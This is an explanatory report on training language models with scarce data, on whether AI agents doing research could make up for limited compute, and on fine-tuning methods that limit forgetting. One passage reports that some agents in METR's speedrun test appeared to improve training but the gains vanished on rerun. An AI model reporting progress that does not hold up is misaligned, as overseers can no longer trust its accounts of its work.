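Regularisation can reduce overfitting. One form, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. When they made weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual, bigger models were consistently better, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the ordinary method would with 2.09 times as much text.

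That model made eight passes over the text and was 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little data. It therefore took about 1,100 times as much compute as a single pass with a model of the recommended size. (The ordinary method it beat was also using large models and repeated text, so the extra cost of the regularised version alone is much smaller.)

Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged the models' predictions. Such an ensemble may work because each model happens to learn different features of the text. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each matched the ordinary method trained on 3.75 times as much text. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as the team's usual rule for ensembles implies, training all five took ten times as much compute as training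 the single regularised model. The team's headline figure of 5.17x is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every input. Distillation avoids most of this. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that and the original text. The new model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. Training this way takes more than eight times as much compute as training a single model, but users run only the new one.

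In a further test, the team continued training a Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models beat a model trained on the full 73 billion. The comparison favored the ensemble because the team had improved the training settings for the small dataset but used the original ones for the 73-billion-token model. Reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed between updates, accounted for over a third of the improvement on the small dataset.

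### The Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this problem into a public contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much data. The record set on the day of that report took about 44 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which by the contest's own conversion is roughly 9,000 times the compute of the simple one-pass baseline.

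In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute needed to train an ensemble. Instead of training every member from scratch, they saved a copy of one model every two passes, then raised the learning rate to push the model towards a different solution. Each new copy also learned from the previous one's predictions, and a final step set each copy's weight in the ensemble. This method matched a 256-pass ensemble after about 56 passes.

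The gains from additional passes then shrank. At 256 passes, the method was as good as having about 12 times as much text, and at 960 passes, about 12.9 times. Each pass also takes more compute than usual, because the data goes through ten of the model's 30 layers five times. The 960 passes therefore take at least 2,200 times as much compute as one ordinary pass with a model of that size.

A lab with a fixed stock of chips could hardly supply such multiples of compute at frontier scale. Even if training compute kept growing 5x a year, a thousandfold increase would take just over four years.

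The contest's one-hour track is more encouraging because it limits compute as well as data, allowing each entry eight chips for at most an hour. On 27 February, an ensemble in the unlimited track needed 6 hours and 44 minutes on eight chips to reach a loss of 3.264. By 18 March, a one-hour entry had reached 3.252 with the same text and about a seventh of the compute. This is direct evidence of progress with both inputs fixed. But early gains in a new contest come easily, and many of the improvements were existing ideas that nobody had added to the baseline. Entrants also choose their changes using the same loss that decides the contest, so some of the gain may not carry over to other text.

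Nobody has shown that the savings hold at trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues predict that theirs will, based on experiments with 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues found that repeating data helped less as models grew, but they didn't test ensembles.

### Hiding words instead of predicting the next one

Diffusion language models might also get more from repeated text. An ordinary model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, so a second pass repeats the same prediction tasks. A text diffusion model typically learns by filling in tokens hidden at random, so hiding different tokens turns the same sentence into a new task. However, the model learns only from predicting the hidden tokens. If training hides half the tokens on average, the model needs two passes, and twice the compute, to make as many predictions as an ordinary model makes in one. *Data-Constrained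 Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies ordinary models and masked models, which also learn from hidden tokens, under a fixed stock of text.

### Text written by models

Synthetic text can be as simple as a paraphrase. Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. Training on these rewrites worked better than repeating the original documents for very small models, but no better for a model with 600 million parameters. The researchers extrapolate that rewriting would be ineffective for models with about 7 billion parameters or more.

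They didn't count the compute used for paraphrasing. Writing a token with their paraphraser takes about 3.4 billion FLOP, and training a 600-million-parameter model on it takes 3.6 billion, so paraphrasing nearly doubles the total compute. For their smallest model, writing a token takes about 40 times as much compute as training on it. They also didn't count the text used to train the paraphraser.

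Writing new documents gives better results than rewording old ones. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a method by Yang and colleagues that finds pairs of documents on similar subjects and trains a model to write one from the other. Models of 3 and 6 billion parameters trained partly on its output got up to about 60 per cent of the benefit of 20 times as much real text. The method needs extra compute to find the pairs, train the generating model and produce the text. If the generating model were as large as the final model, generating each token would take about a third as much compute as training on it.

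One kind of synthetic data also seems to save compute. Lee and colleagues, whose work the same post describes, first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from grids of cells that change by simple rules. The patterns contain no language, but the model then learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and training on them first worked better than training first on ten times as much web text. The post's author expects methods that save both data and compute to run out, after which saving data will increasingly mean using more compute.

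Patel counts reinforcement learning as synthetic data too, because the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task and learns from the ones that pass an automatic check. The check adds information that the original text didn't contain, which paraphrasing can't do. But the model must already have some chance of succeeding, and labs pay human experts for worked examples that give it that chance.

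## Whether AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power

AI systems now do some of the research that labs use to find better methods and data. If they could do much more of it, a lab might keep improving its models even when it couldn't get more chips. That would depend on the feedback loop Eth and Davidson described, in which better AI finds better algorithms and those algorithms produce better AI. In their economic model, presented in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, progress speeds up if this loop is stronger than diminishing returns and dies down if it is weaker.

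### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turned the loop into a condition they could roughly check against data. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. One point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

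The condition comes from following one improvement around the loop:

1. A lab makes its algorithms 10 per cent more efficient.
2. Its next models are more capable as a result. In past data, 10 per cent more training compute added about 0.62 points to the index, and the calculation assumes that 10 per cent more efficiency does the same.
3. The more capable models do more research, which raises the lab's total research effort by some percentage for each point.
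4. Further improvements are now harder to find. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so the lab needs about 10 per cent more effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

If the models in step 3 add more than 10 per cent to research effort, progress speeds up. If they add less, it slows down, though it doesn't stop, because people and models are still doing research. In general form, the condition is

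return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, here ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The last term is 6.5, the number of index points that a lab gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural-log scale). If x is the unknown middle term, then

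1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual response from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers claimed a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, the models in the example above would add about 5.5 per cent to research effort, but the lab needed 10 per cent. The speed-up over all 16 points would have had to be about twelvefold to meet the condition.

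### The weak inputs

The estimate of how much research effort rises with capability is the weakest of the three numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. They think the engineers very likely overestimated their speed-up. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered the engineers' own work, which is only part of research, so total effort probably rose by less than their answers imply.

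However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the last doubling of research speed took fewer than about 4.5 points, the loop passed the threshold during that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The return to research matters just as much. It depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, and only the rate of algorithmic progress varies.

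| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x (the reconstruction by Gundlach's team) | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3x (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x (Anson Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's figure, even 9 per cent per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, because labs run far more AI systems on research than they did a year ago. That would push the threshold back up.

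The 6.5 figure comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Experiments by Gundlach's team suggest that some new methods help only in larger training runs. If so, a lab with fixed compute would gain fewer points from those methods, and each point would have to contribute more.

An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might get rapidly better at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while its broader abilities improve much more slowly.

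### Whether thinking can replace chips

The calculation so far treats research effort as a single quantity, but research combines thinking with experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. It is roughly the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the price of computing halves relative to researchers' pay, a lab with an elasticity of 0 keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, much as a delivery firm needs one driver per van however cheap vans become. With an elasticity of 1, the lab doubles its compute per researcher, and with an elasticity of 2.58 it uses six times as much as before.

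The same number determines how much a lab could gain from a flood of AI researchers. If K is research compute and L is labour, both measured relative to today, and the two count equally, economists often write research effort as

effort = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = (elasticity − 1)/elasticity

The table shows what happens when labour rises a hundredfold and compute doesn't change.

| Elasticity | Research effort |
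|---|---|
| 0 | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 1 | 10x |
| 2.58 | 35x |

With an elasticity of 0.5, effort could never more than double, even with unlimited labour.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the companies' compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour an excellent replacement for compute. Their second gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace compute.

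The two models give different results because they define the second input differently. The first model uses raw compute, which became far cheaper relative to wages, and labs responded by using much more of it per employee. The second model uses the number of experiments a lab can run at close to frontier scale. Frontier AI models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which is what we would expect if researchers were of little use without large experiments.

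Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu say their results are qualitatively similar in every check they ran, but when they calculated compute prices another way, the first model's estimate fell to 0.89, which crosses the line from inputs that can replace each other to inputs that can't. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input their second model is supposed to study. The 10 per cent estimate for OpenAI's final training runs also suggests that a third is far too low.

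### More tasks, or cheaper ones

AI could contribute more to research by taking on tasks that only people can do now, or by doing its existing tasks with less compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both. Suppose a lab's models can write the code for an experiment but can't judge which experiments are worth running. If the models come to need only a thousandth of the compute, the lab soon has more code than its researchers can use. If the models instead learn to do every task but need as much compute as before for each one, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work.

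For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli calculates how many times it doubles when cumulative research doubles. Both results have to exceed one.

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to a pooled estimate, while research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, so efficiency barely passes the threshold of 1, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Capability passes easily, with a ratio of 3.45, but its interval of 0.60 to 8.22 also includes values below 1.

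An acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't a probability, because the inputs are too poor to support one. The result depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

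The capability estimate is probably too generous. Tadepalli bases it on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The calculation assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as the tasks in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60 per cent of the work that still required people. At the recent pace of growth, AI would take over roughly 92 per cent of the remaining work each year, which is hard to reconcile with how much labs still rely on people.

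The model leaves out experimental compute. Tadepalli acknowledges this and calls the paper a theory of how AI labour could contribute. The paper is therefore much more relevant to whether AI could replace human researchers than to whether those AI researchers could manage without more chips.

### AI agents in an open contest

Some of the best direct evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. In an April note, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

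In July, METR (2026) published a comparison of how much progress agents and people make on the same budget. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two make equal progress. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record suggested that people need about 16 hours to make training 1 per cent faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

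METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, giving them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest by then.

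The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1 per cent improvement, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The size of the improvement is small and does not change with this assumption.

For a lab short of chips, how the agents spent money is more discouraging than how little they achieved. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents used compute in place of thought, but a lab with too few chips needs to do the reverse. METR attributes this partly to its own setup, which gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. It expects a better setup to cost less but not to achieve much more.

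METR didn't test people working with agents, which is how most labs use them. The study also left out newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Some of these may do much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs on what seems to be a different version of the contest. It ranks Fable 5 first at "81.7% closed", compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8. These are the company's own results, and Fable 5 apparently ran for 8.7 days while Opus 4.8 ran for only three. Even so, they are a reason not to treat METR's figures as a lasting limit.

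### Picking the low apples

If an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, why not run it ten times? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a short robot in an orchard. It picks the low apples quickly, but a second robot of the same height finds nothing left to pick. Their formula for the share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

share left = λ × e^(−h−a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

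where λ is the share within the agent's reach, and h and a are the amounts of human and agent searching. Suppose that a fifth of the improvements are within reach, and that for the same money the agent searches ten times as fast as a person.

| Budget (arbitrary units) | Found by the agent alone | Found by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 39.3% |
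| 10 | 20.0% | 63.2% |

The agent is ahead until the budget reaches almost 2, which is its expenditure horizon. After that, extra spending on it is nearly wasted.

In this model, each new generation of agents produces a jump in progress, and people then continue at their old rate until the next generation arrives. The loop can still sustain itself if each generation's discoveries make the next one capable of finding enough of the harder improvements. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain, which nobody knows.

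The known successes fit this pattern reasonably well. Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to his small training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by around 11 per cent. Muon, a training algorithm that people invented while working on the speedrun, cut training time by 21 per cent on its own, and much larger models now use it. Google says that its AlphaEvolve agent found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide compute. That saving is valuable, but the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3x a year, which means it grows by the same percentage in roughly two days.

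Cunningham and Shetty say in one place that agents in March 2026 were worth about a week of professional work, and in another that they were worth about a month. They expect agents to do worst at pre-training, where testing whether an idea works at scale requires expensive runs. Pre-training is also the part of research that a chip shortage would hurt most.

### What the labs report

The labs' own figures are more impressive, but they are self-reported, and most measure activity rather than discoveries. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 chose better half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

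Other results in the company's report on Mythos Preview are more modest. Four of the 18 staff surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. According to the same report and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complex debugging.

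Estimates from outside the labs are lower. Technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4x to 2x, though such self-reports can be badly wrong. A 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made software engineers less productive.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, since a lab wouldn't use scarce chips this way without some benefit. But the share must have been 1 per cent or less at the start, so it can't grow a hundredfold again, and if the stock of chips were fixed, some of the growth would take compute away from experiments.

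Forecasters expect some acceleration but disagree on how much. In August 2025, METR asked two groups how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) said 8 per cent. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark and METR's respondents could both be right, because an AI that does all the research would still face diminishing returns and limited compute.

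### If the growth of compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if AI labour couldn't replace compute. In their model, capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and the growth of algorithms depends only on experimental compute. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, and together these facts imply that

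future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If horizons double every seven months and compute growth then halves, horizons will double every 14 months. If compute stops growing, horizon growth will fall towards zero.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. Completing them 80 per cent of the time would take seven years longer than on the old trend. The delay is greater for the higher standard because AI would reach it later, after more years of slow growth.

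As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which compute varied but methods stayed nearly the same. Horizons rose with compute much as their model predicts, though they levelled off somewhat among the largest models. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it can't show whether algorithms would have kept improving without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume they would not, so their forecast is best read as a pessimistic scenario for progress when chips are scarce.

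The dates are also based on the seven-month doubling time reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR later estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months. If that pace is real, AI will pass more milestones before any slowdown begins, and the delays will be shorter.

### Experiments that could settle it

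In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate over a software intelligence explosion needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest some. For example, a lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would directly measure what Whitfill and Wu had to infer from prices. It would be expensive, but using AI agents as the labour would make it cheaper.

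The cheapest way to find out is for a lab to ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If they expected little from either alone but nearly double the progress from both together, a shortage of chips would hold back AI researchers as well as human ones. The managers could be wrong, but they have seen many projects delayed by a lack of chips or ideas, and nobody outside the labs has comparable data.

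## Training methods that limit forgetting

Better algorithms, better data and automated research mostly improve a lab's next model. To improve a model that people already use, a lab has to change weights that also store its older skills, and ordinary fine-tuning often damages those skills. Newer training methods do far less damage, at least in small models trained on a few tasks chosen by researchers.

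### How a second task damages the first

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network sums that involve 1, such as 1 + 4, and then sums that involve 2. As it learned the new sums, it forgot the old ones.

A network with only two weights can show why. Its output is

output = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

Task A requires an output of 2 when both inputs, x1 and x2, are 1. Task B requires an output of 3 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Suppose training on A has left both weights at 1, so the output for A is correct, and each step of training on B then halves the remaining error.

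| Steps on task B | w1 | w2 | Output for B (target 3) | Output for A (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Many | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Every step that helps B hurts A, because both tasks use w1. Yet setting w1 = 3 and w2 = −1 would get both tasks right. Training on B alone never finds that solution, because B's error doesn't depend on w2.

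In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of overlap in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. When they trained one copy to write summaries and another to complete code, the two tasks relied mostly on different weights. The overlap was greater when they trained a single copy on summaries and then code, so learning to code probably changed weights that summarising needed. Some of the increase may come from the method, though, because the first comparison was between two separately trained copies and the second was within one.

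A model can score worse on an old task while still having the knowledge it needs. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Zheng and colleagues in which some of the lost performance was recoverable. The model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it properly to the old task, and freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this.

### Replay, penalties and protected weights

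The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. If the two-weight network trained on A and B together, w1 would rise and w2 would fall until both answers were right. Replay also works on real language models. Hou and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues continued pre-training models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new text, and that mixing in a small share of the original data kept forgetting close to negligible. OpenAI used a similar mixture when it trained InstructGPT on human preferences. But replay requires keeping the old data, which takes storage and, as Chen and colleagues point out, may raise privacy problems.

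A penalty on changing important weights avoids the need for old data. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It minimises

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (w_i − w_i*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, w_i* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how important weight i was to the old task. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to that weight, so it is large when a small change in the weight would change the answers a lot. The method has to store w_i* and F_i for every weight, which is 14 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters.

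In the two-weight network, A depends equally on both weights, so both have an F of 1. If λ is also 1, training on B stops at w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, and the outputs for A and B are both wrong by 1. A would stay correct if w2 fell by as much as w1 rose. The penalty can't account for this because it treats each weight separately, so here it reduces forgetting only by also reducing learning.

Low-rank adapters leave the original weights alone. The usual method, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

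W′ = W + B × A

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it contains 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so a developer can prevent forgetting by keeping a separate adapter for each task. However, the system then has to select the right adapter, and what it learns in one task doesn't help with the next. If all the tasks share one adapter, training on one task can overwrite what the adapter learned from another.

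A single adapter doesn't necessarily protect the model's general abilities either. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. The model learned less and forgot more with a LoRA adapter than with ordinary fine-tuning.

*CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) freezes the whole model and learns small edits to the signals that pass between its layers. Similar tasks share most of an edit, and each task keeps a small private part that later tasks can't change. On a standard benchmark and a sequence of 15 tasks, this method beat the strongest adapter methods and forgot less. To find the right private part, the system pools its predictions over the first prompts of a task. That suits a benchmark, but a chatbot's users may switch subjects with every message.

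Developers can also restrict training to a few weights. Liu and Wan's team estimates how much each weight contributes to the model's predictions on old tasks, then makes smaller updates to the most important ones. PackNet, an older method, reserves a different set of weights for each task. Other designs add a large table of memory slots, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. Training can then change only the slots that the model reads often for the new material and rarely for other text. These methods work best when old and new knowledge are separate, and a long series of tasks would gradually use up the free weights or slots.

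### Why training on a model's own answers forgets less

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to copy answers someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it produced itself, an approach called on-policy training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that this difference has a large effect on forgetting.

Researchers used either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning to train copies of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters on one new task each, either mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. The researchers tried dozens of settings for each method to compare copies that had done equally well on the new task. The copies trained by reinforcement learning scored almost the same as before on general benchmarks, while the fine-tuned ones got much worse. In mathematics, even a small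 gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on those benchmarks. They saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

Their explanation is that a task often has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the old model's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) is the new model's, then

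KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y)/p(y))

The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows the more often the new model gives answers that the old one rarely gave.

To study this with little compute, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any label with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a picture of a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

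Suppose the old network gives each even label a probability of 18 per cent and each odd label 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning rewards all the even labels, so it can raise each of them to 20 per cent, which gives a KL divergence of ln(0.20/0.18), or about 0.11. A fine-tuning dataset might instead label every even digit as 0. A network that learned this perfectly would get the same score on the task, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.18), or about 1.71, which is about 16 times as large.

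Across hundreds of training runs, the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting of the old task with an R² of 0.96. Divergence in the opposite direction reached 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. The relationship was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

Further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on the KL divergence itself, not on some other feature of reinforcement learning. When the researchers calculated the set of correct labels closest to the old network's behaviour and fine-tuned on those, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning. A version of reinforcement learning that learned only from the model's own correct answers still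 forgot little, while a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as fine-tuning. These two results are evidence against another group's explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers.

Some researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights. Shenfeld's team traced this pattern to 16-bit rounding, which discarded very small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the changes were no longer limited to a few weights, and the models performed just as well.

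This finding is useful in practice because a developer can measure KL divergence during training without any old data. Nobody yet knows why a large divergence on one task harms performance on others. The team also proved that reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution, but only under conditions that neural networks generally don't meet.

A later study supports the main result over a longer sequence of tasks. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters three tasks in turn: acting in a simulated household, shopping online and answering questions by searching. Its average score rose from 39 to 73 per cent, and its scores on the earlier tasks ended only 1.5 points below their peaks. When the team fine-tuned the same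 model on four areas of mathematics in turn, scores on the earlier areas fell 42 points from their peaks. The tasks differ, so these results don't directly compare the two methods.

The same team's remedy attaches a general description of the solution procedure to each training problem, such as "isolate the variable, solve, and verify the result". This reduced the drop in mathematics scores from 42 points to 7. But the final scores and the drops imply that the model's peak scores in the earlier areas averaged about 64 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning and only 36 per cent with the new method, so it had much less to forget. Its final average across all four areas was 25 per cent, slightly below the 26 per cent it scored before any of this training.

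### One model as teacher and student

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and for many jobs a developer has only examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get on-policy training from examples by using one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the question and an expert's answer to it. It reads the student's answer and calculates the probabilities it would have given to each next token.
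3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, as a running average.

The method relies on in-context learning to produce a good teacher. On a test of software tools, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 42 per cent of the problems unaided and all of them after seeing an example answer for each. The teacher also stayed close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

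Self-distillation can also be seen as reinforcement learning in which the reward for an answer is

ln(probability with the example) − ln(probability without it)

An answer therefore earns a high reward if the model is much more likely to give it when shown the expert's work. The equivalence is exact only for one direction of the KL divergence, but the team got its best results with the other, so the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works.

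In the main test, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on three skills in sequence, covering chemistry, software tools and medical questions. With self-distillation, it improved at each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell soon after training moved to the next.

The team also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, using Wikipedia articles with about 200,000 tokens in total:

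| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article supplied each time | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might be "Which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025?", which doesn't name a disaster. The self-distilled model answered such questions much better than the fine-tuned one, which suggests that it had learned the facts and not just the wording of the answers. It still did slightly worse than a model given the article along with the question.

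How well self-distillation works depends on how well the model learns from context. On the chemistry task, it did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. If the trend continues, frontier models should benefit more, though three sizes on one task are not much evidence.

Self-distillation also helped a reasoning model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, learn from examples that gave only the final answer. The model scored 31.2 per cent on the medical task before training. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened its answers and reduced its score to 23.5 per cent, while self-distillation raised the score to 43.7 per cent.

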